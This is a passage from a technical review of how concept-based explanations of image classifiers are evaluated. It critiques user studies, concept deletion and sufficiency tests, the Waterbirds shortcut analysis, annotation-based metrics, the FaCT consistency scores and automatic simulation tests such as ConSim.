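On emails, participants did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three didn't differ significantly overall. But when the model was wrong, participants with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. The overall figures imply that both groups were right about 87% of the time when the model was right, so the concepts seem to have helped people resist errors without making them distrust correct labels. The evidence for this is weak, though, with a p-value of 0.047 after correction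 for multiple comparisons.

This result did not hold in the bird task. Both groups with concepts were significantly more accurate than the group without support, while the label-only group was not. But the gain came from birds the model classified correctly. On the birds it got wrong, no differences were significant, and participants with fixed concepts may have done worse than those without support. There is therefore little sign that seeing concepts helps people catch a model's mistakes in general.

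The gain may not depend on what the model detected. A novice can learn where to look from a box labeled "striped chest", whether the box is on or off. Showing another group only the six concept names, without the model's detections, could separate the effect of the names from the effect of the detections.

Two features of the bird experiment also affect how far its results apply. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs that clearly show all six concepts and checked the annotations by hand, which made the task easier than it would be with ordinary photographs from CUB. They also excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and about two thirds of those who failed were in the group without support. The people left in that group may be unusually attentive, so the experiment may underestimate how much support helps.

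#### What happened when people changed concepts

Participants who could change concepts mostly used the option as intended. On birds, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. On emails, where it is harder to tell whether a concept is present, they changed 22% and 9%.

For birds, participants were right 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they hadn't. For emails, changing concepts made no significant difference (82% and 83%). Participants decided when to make a change, so these comparisons aren't randomized. A person who notices a wrong concept may already be looking at the photograph more carefully.

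About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did so (31 of 87 for emails and 30 of 86 for birds). Excluding them raises this group's accuracy on birds from 83% to 86%, which is significantly higher than with the label alone (p = 0.049), but makes no difference on emails. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who used the option may have been more motivated, but doubt that this explains the whole gain, because it would then have appeared with emails too. However, motivation could matter more in an unfamiliar task.

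They attribute the gain mainly to better resistance to the model's errors. Accuracy rose from 60% to 65% on birds the model got wrong, and only from 89% to 91% on birds it got right. But there were four times as many birds that the model got right, so by these rounded figures they added 1.6 points to overall accuracy, while the birds it got wrong added 1.0.

#### Confidence and trust

In the bird experiment, participants who could change concepts were more confident than those without support, with a median of 4 versus 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. In the email experiment, confidence did not differ between the groups. Trust in the model, averaged over eight questions, did not differ significantly between the three supported groups in either experiment.

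When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never changed a concept, the groups did differ on one of the eight questions. Participants who had changed concepts agreed less strongly than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice. On a scale from 1 to 7, their median ratings were 3.5 for emails and 4 for birds, compared with 4 and 5 in the label-only group. Bogani and colleagues suggest that people lose trust when they see the model get concepts wrong. This can be reasonable, since the model was wrong about one item in five.

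#### Two earlier experiments

Bogani and colleagues also discuss two earlier studies that measured performance. Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) found that concept explanations improved people's play in two game-like tasks. The 15 participants in each group played without help before and after a session with explanations, so the study shows what people learned, not how well they decide while seeing an explanation.

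Furby and colleagues (2025) let people change the concepts of a bottleneck model that advised them on Blackjack. They found some evidence that this helped when the model was relatively inaccurate, but each group had only 13 people, who had to set yes-or-no concepts with sliders. In a second experiment, participants with expertise in dermatology classified images. It had no comparison groups that worked without support, saw only the model's label, or saw concepts they couldn't change, so it can't separate the value of the concepts from the value of the model's advice.

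### Testing contributions on people

Participants in Bogani and colleagues' study saw whether the model had detected a concept, but not how much that concept contributed to the prediction, so a concept that decided the label could have the same box as one that barely mattered.

Changing a concept gave some indirect information. The head in these models is linear and has no constant, and activations run from −1 to 1. A click moves the activation from $c_j$ to the opposite extreme, $\tilde c_j$, which is −1 or 1, and changes the logit by

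$$w_j(\tilde c_j - c_j)$$

Suppose "striped chest" has a weight of 0.8 for Savannah and an activation of −0.5. A click that raises the activation to 1 raises the logit by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The label changes only if the logit was between −1.2 and 0, so someone who sees only the label learns whether the concept could change the decision but not how large its contribution was.

A study could test contributions directly by adding one group that sees the six boxes with a bar for each contribution and another that sees the same bars in shuffled order. If both groups did equally well, the contribution values would add nothing beyond the appearance of the bars. Even if the true bars helped, this would show only that they are useful for the decision, since people can also decide well for reasons the model did not use.

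Class averages have received even less scrutiny. Rao and colleagues judged DN-CBM's class lists themselves, and their survey covered only single units. Participants in Bogani and colleagues' study saw explanations for only one item at a time.

A test of class lists could ask people to predict which photographs the classifier labels "junkyard". One group would see the averages for that class, and another would see only the word "junkyard". A list of things that everyone expects in a junkyard would give the first group little advantage. If the list showed that the classifier relied on watermarks, the first group could correctly predict that the classifier would label a watermarked photograph of a car park "junkyard".

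## Tests that do not depend on how an explanation looks

The results of a study with human judges depend on the judges as well as the explanation. Tests that need no judges change the concepts or the image and recompute the prediction, or compare the explanation with annotations. They produce a number that doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the explanation convincing.

### Keeping or removing concepts

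A sufficiency test shows whether the top concepts are enough to produce the label. It ranks the concepts by their contribution to the predicted class, keeps the first $n$, sets all other activations to zero and recomputes the prediction. A comprehensiveness test deletes the first $n$ and keeps the rest. If the explanation is faithful, the label should usually stay the same in the first test and change in the second, and both results should occur more often than with $n$ concepts chosen at random.

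Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran both tests on a classifier without a fixed linear head. It has one concept layer for images and another for text, so a class name such as "barbershop" also gets concept activations. To score a class, the model multiplies the image's activation for each concept by the class name's activation for that concept, adds the five largest products and rescales the sum. The class name's activation serves as the weight, and each rescaled product is a contribution.

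On ImageNet, the classifier is 81.7% accurate when nothing is deleted. The table gives its accuracy after each change:

| Number of concepts | Keep the top ones | Keep random ones | Delete the top ones | Delete random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 70.7% | 36.2% | 31.6% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 54.9% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 76.4% | 3.9% | 22.1% |

Results on the bird photographs in CUB were similar. Keeping only the top three concepts lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.6%, while deleting them lowered it to 7.6%. The random concepts came only from those with a positive contribution. A typical prediction has about ten of these, so a random draw often includes some of the top concepts, which makes the comparison demanding.

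The result for keeping five concepts is less impressive than it looks because the label can hardly change. The model adds up only five products per class, so keeping the predicted class's top five concepts leaves its sum unchanged, while other classes can only lose terms.

With a linear head, much more of the outcome follows from the definition of a contribution, because deleting concepts lowers the logit by exactly the sum of their contributions. Deleting the $n$ concepts with the largest contributions therefore always lowers it at least as much as deleting $n$ random ones. The test does measure how concentrated the evidence is. If a class has only five nonzero weights, deleting those five concepts removes everything but the constant. In the earlier example with 50 positive contributions, deleting the top five removes 4.0 of 13.0.

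These tests can't show whether the concept names are right, because shuffling the names would change no prediction. A concept layer made of random directions would also beat the random deletions.

Deleting a concept affects the label less predictably than the logit, because the label also depends on the rival classes. In the earlier example of oranges and lemons, "citrus fruit" contributes most to the orange logit, but deleting it lowers orange's average lead over lemon by only 0.3, while deleting "an orange color" lowers it by 1.6. Deleting concepts in the order that lowers the logit fastest therefore does not always change the label fastest.

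#### Adding evidence instead

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues tested whether the units measure what their names describe. An object detector marked which concepts were present in each test image, and the experimenters raised the activations of those concepts by a fixed amount. If the names are accurate, this should improve classification. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on CUB. When they assigned the marks to the wrong concepts, accuracy fell to 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on CUB.

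This looks like good evidence that the names match the units, but it has a possible flaw. For the training images, Shi and colleagues gave the detector only the concepts listed for the image's true class. If they marked the test images in the same way, the marks contain information about the true class. Raising the units associated with that class would then improve accuracy even if those units recognized the class and not the named concepts. Reassigning the marks would remove that gain too. A detector that searches for every concept in every image would avoid the problem.

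The size of the change also affects ImageNet accuracy, which fell to 77.3% at four times the strength. Replacing all activations with the detector's yes-or-no marks reduced accuracy to 49.4%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to missed detections and the loss of graded values.

### Separating birds from their backgrounds

Rao and colleagues tested DN-CBM on Waterbirds-100, a dataset whose training photographs show every landbird on land and every waterbird on water. In the test photographs, bird type and background are unrelated, so a classifier that learned to identify birds by their background will make mistakes.

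They trained a new head for the two classes and kept only the five largest weights for each. Then they read the concept names and sorted them by hand. "Sparrow", "parrot" and "crow" were the bird concepts for landbirds, and "gull" and "ducks" were those for waterbirds. The remaining five included "forest", "beach" and "canoeing". They measured accuracy with all ten concepts, with only the bird concepts, and with only the others:

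| Test photographs | All concepts | Bird concepts only | No bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Landbirds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |

The concept names matter in this test because Rao and colleagues used them to choose which concepts to delete. If the names had been shuffled, the two groups of concepts would have been arbitrary, and there would be no reason to expect this pattern. In the last column, without the bird concepts, the classifier is usually right when the background matches the bird and usually wrong when it doesn't. Guessing would be right half the time, so the remaining concepts do follow the background.

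The bird concepts' names are not entirely accurate. With the other concepts removed, accuracy is still 10 points lower for landbirds on water than on land, and 20 points lower for waterbirds on land than on water. The background should make little difference if the bird concepts responded only to birds, so "gull" and "ducks" probably respond partly to water.

The experiment shows that both classes relied on two separable kinds of evidence, one of which was a shortcut. It doesn't show the order of the concepts within each group. "Sparrow" may matter more or less than "crow", and the "sparrow" concept may respond to many small birds besides sparrows. The result comes from a small head made for two classes, so it can't confirm the class lists for "cliff" or "harbor" in the Places365 model.

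A comparison with random groups would strengthen the evidence. There are only 100 ways to keep three of the five landbird concepts and two of the five waterbird concepts, so one could try them all and see whether the choice based on names gives the best accuracy.

### Comparing explanations with annotations

An explanation can be scored against human annotations of the concepts, where these exist. Aysel and colleagues propose three such scores and apply them to a post-hoc CBM, which learns a direction for each concept from example images with and without it. Their version recognized 59.1% of the birds in CUB, compared with 75.4% for the same backbone without a concept layer.

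**The concept global importance metric (CGIM)** is for class-level explanations. For each class, it takes a list $g_k$ with one value per concept and compares it with the annotated list $v_k$, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The score is the cosine similarity

$$\frac{g_k \cdot v_k}{\lVert g_k\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}$$

which is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. There are three versions, where $g_k$ contains the weights, the mean activations or the average contributions. Aysel and colleagues also compute the score for each concept by comparing its values across all classes.

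A meaningful explanation was expected to score close to 1. With average contributions, no class scored above about 0.43. The concept "black eye colour" scored 0.82 for its mean activations but −0.63 for its weights and −0.33 for its average contributions.

These low scores are hard to interpret. Most birds have black eyes, so this concept does little to distinguish species, and there is no reason for a classifier to give it a large positive weight in every class. Adding the same amount to a concept's weights in all classes can also change the score for the weights, but it does not change any predicted probability. For example, if three classes all have the annotation 1 for a concept, and their weights are 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3, the similarity is 0. Adding 1 to each weight raises it to 0.96.

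CGIM also measures agreement with people, not faithfulness, so a correct list for a classifier that relies on backgrounds should score low.

**The concept existence metric (CEM)** is for single images. It ranks the concepts for one prediction and gives the share of the top ones that the annotations mark as present. Aysel and colleagues compared three rankings:

| Concepts ranked by | Top concept is present | Top five are present, on average |
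|---|---|---|
| Activation | 84.3% | 77.2% |
| Weight | 39.2% | 37.1% |
| Contribution | 49.3% | 41.2% |

For a photograph of an American redstart, the concept "white throat" contributed most to the prediction, although the bird's throat is black. About half of the top contributions came from concepts that the annotations mark as absent. Even for correctly classified birds, the top concept was present only 55.4% of the time.

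Some of these absent concepts, like the woodpecker's missing "rosy breast", may be legitimate reasons for a prediction, but CEM counts them as errors. Ranking by activation gives the best CEM score even though it ignores the weights, so this score alone is not enough to choose a ranking.

**The concept location metric (CLM)** tests whether the concept layer found a concept in the right place. Aysel and colleagues weight the network's feature maps by the concept's direction to make a heatmap, then take its most active area. A concept passes if this area contains the center of the relevant body part. They could match 89 of the 112 concepts to one of 12 annotated parts.

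The top-ranked concept passed 13.3% of the time when the area covered a twelfth of the image, 33.4% when it covered a quarter, and 59.0% when it covered half. An area of the same size placed at random would contain a given point 8.3%, 25% and 50% of the time, so the heatmaps did only slightly better than chance. Aysel and colleagues acknowledge that the heatmaps may not show a concept's true location, since the classifier wasn't designed to produce them.

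### Tracing concepts to pixels

A network can also be designed so that each concept has an exact map. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built one from B-cos layers, which have no constants and multiply their input by weights that depend on that input. For a given image these weights are fixed numbers, and several layers in a row amount to a single matrix. An SAE without constants sits between two layers, and the rest of the network receives only the features that the SAE rebuilds. Two exact sums follow:

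$$c_j = \sum_{p} \tilde w_{jp}(x)\, x_p \qquad\qquad z_k = \sum_j \tilde w_{kj}(c)\, c_j$$

The first divides the activation of concept $j$, summed over all positions in the image, among the pixel values $x_p$, and the second divides the logit among the concepts. For one photograph of a school bus, a concept for the color yellow accounts for 4.3% of the logit, and its map shows which pixels activated it. On ImageNet, the networks lose less than 3 points of accuracy compared with the same B-cos networks without an SAE.

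In another photograph, the network mistook basketball for volleyball. Concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both classes, while another concept contributed only to volleyball. An ordinary heatmap of the two logits didn't make clear why the network confused the two sports.

Exact sums still don't guarantee that a contribution predicts the effect of deleting a concept. Take the earlier head in which a rusty car counts extra, with a logit of $1.5\,c_{\text{corrosion}} + 0.5\,c_{\text{car}} + c_{\text{corrosion}}\,c_{\text{car}}$. One could write it as

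$$(1.5 + c_{\text{car}})\,c_{\text{corrosion}} + 0.5\,c_{\text{car}}$$

When corrosion has an activation of 2 and the car has an activation of 1, corrosion contributes 5.0 and the car contributes 0.5, for a logit of 5.5. But deleting the car lowers the logit by 2.5, because it also lowers the weight of corrosion.

Deletion is therefore a valid test for this kind of network. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts from most to least important and found that both the logit and the accuracy fell faster when they ranked concepts by contribution than when they used other importance measures, including the Sobol indices used in *CRAFT*. In an early layer, deleting just a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts contribute to every decision, much as a constant would. When the researchers protected them from deletion, ranking by contribution still did better than the other measures.

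#### Consistency across images

An exact map shows where a concept is, but not whether it responds to the same thing from one image to the next. For this, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues introduce the C²-score. DINOv2, a separate vision network, supplies features for every position in an image. Averaging these features with the concept's map as weights gives a vector $e_I$ that describes what the concept responded to in image $I$. The consistency of the concept is

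$$\sum_{I \neq J} s_I\, s_J \cos(e_I, e_J)$$

where $s_I$ is the concept's share of activation on image $I$, so strongly activating images count most. The C²-score is the average consistency of all concepts minus the consistency of a made-up concept with random maps.

The subtraction keeps the comparison fair to methods whose concepts apply to many classes. Random maps have a consistency of about 0.0005 across ImageNet but 0.40 within a single class, because photographs of the same class resemble each other. Without the subtraction, concepts limited to one class would look consistent simply because their images are alike.

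In the last block of a ResNet-50, the concepts in FaCT scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the network's individual channels. The score's ranking of concepts also correlated positively with the ratings of all 38 participants in a user study.

The C²-score doesn't use concept names or class weights, so a unit that always responds to beaks would score well even if it had the wrong name and no class used it. For most concepts, the calculation covers only the top 5% of activating images, so it provides little information about weaker activations. The score also relies on DINOv2 to determine which image regions are similar, so it can miss similarities that DINOv2 doesn't represent.

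### Perturbing the image

In *ConceptSMILE* (2026), Mollapour and colleagues call for independent audits of concept explanations. They test an explanation from outside by editing the photograph, rather than the concepts, and seeing how the concept scores respond.

A simple version of such a test divides a photograph into regions, hides many random combinations of them and records a concept's activation each time. A linear model then estimates how much each region adds:

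$$c_j \approx \beta_0 + \sum_r \beta_r m_r$$

where $m_r$ is 1 if region $r$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Suppose "corrosion" has an activation of 2.0 on a junkyard photograph, and the estimates are 0.3 for a rusty car and 1.6 for a brown hillside. The bar for "corrosion" would look right to a reader who can see the rusty car, but it would mostly reflect the hillside.

This kind of test covers the part of the network between the pixels and the concept layer, which deletion tests skip. But photographs with hidden regions are unlike those the network was trained on. A gray patch may itself activate a concept, and a blurred one may give a different result. The linear model can also fit poorly. For example, if either of two rusty cars is enough to activate "corrosion" fully, hiding one has no effect while the other is visible, and no fixed value per car describes this exactly. An audit should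 therefore report how well the linear model fits and whether the result holds for more than one way of hiding regions.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

An explanation that describes a classifier correctly should help someone predict what the classifier will do. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into an automatic test of concept explanations. A language model receives the explanation in place of a human reader and tries to predict the classifier's outputs. This tests the concepts and their presentation together, because a correct concept with an obscure name won't help the reader.

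The useful measure is how much an explanation improves predictions of the classifier's labels. If a language model correctly predicts 80 of 100 labels from common sense alone and 83 when it also has a list of concepts, the list added three correct predictions. The photographs should include some that the classifier gets wrong, since common sense is a poor guide to its labels for those.

An explanation can also reveal the label that a reader is supposed to predict from it. Shi and colleagues describe an image that their classifier wrongly labeled "barbershop", mainly because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the image contains no such sign. Anyone who saw that concept at the top of the list would predict the classifier's label without learning what in the image had activated the concept. A stricter test would use the explanations of some images to predict the classifier's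 labels for others.

Kumar and Ahuja (2025) measure unfaithfulness with a formula instead of relying on a reader's judgment. Their measure is meant for methods that extract concepts from a trained network. A linear model combines the concepts to reproduce the network's outputs, and the measure is how far its outputs differ from the network's across all classes. They chose a simple model because a complex one could reproduce the outputs in ways that the explanation doesn't show.

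Comparing the logits of all classes matters because the label depends on the differences between them. If the true logits are 3.5 for junkyard and 0.2 for car park, an imitation with logits of 3.5 and 3.0 has no error for the predicted class. But junkyard's lead falls from 3.3 to 0.5, which makes the decision look closer than it was.

Kumar and Ahuja also propose testing the measure itself by checking that random concepts score as less faithful. This requirement is sensible for a short list of concepts, but with enough random directions, a linear model can rebuild the features and therefore the logits. A concept bottleneck model with a linear head has no error on this measure, regardless of how its concepts are named.

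### Which test checks what

| Test | What it checks | Where it can disagree with another test |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Ahuja's measure | The arithmetic: whether a simple sum of concepts reproduces the outputs for all classes | Enough random directions pass, but their names would fail a comparison with annotations. |
| Keeping or deleting the top concepts | The ranking, and how few concepts carry the decision | "Citrus fruit" ranks first by its effect on the logit, but "an orange color" does more to decide the label. |
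| Deleting a named group, as on Waterbirds | The meaning of the group's names, and whether the classes rely on it | The group can behave as expected while single concepts in it, such as "gull", partly respond to the background. |
| CGIM | The class summary, compared with human annotations | A faithful summary of a classifier that relies on backgrounds gets a low score. |
| CEM | The meaning of the top concepts on one image | Ranking by activation scores best here, but ranking by contribution lowers the logit faster. |
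| CLM | The meaning, by location | "Red wing" can be present and pass CEM while its heatmap peaks on the head. |
| C²-score | The meaning, by consistency and without names | A unit that always responds to water scores well, even if its name is "ducks" and it fails CEM. |
| Perturbing the image | The meaning, by what changes the activation | Deleting "corrosion" can change the label even if hiding the rust doesn't change "corrosion". |
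| ConSim | The explanation as a whole, by how well it predicts the classifier | A concept that names the class makes prediction easy, even if nothing in the picture matches it. |
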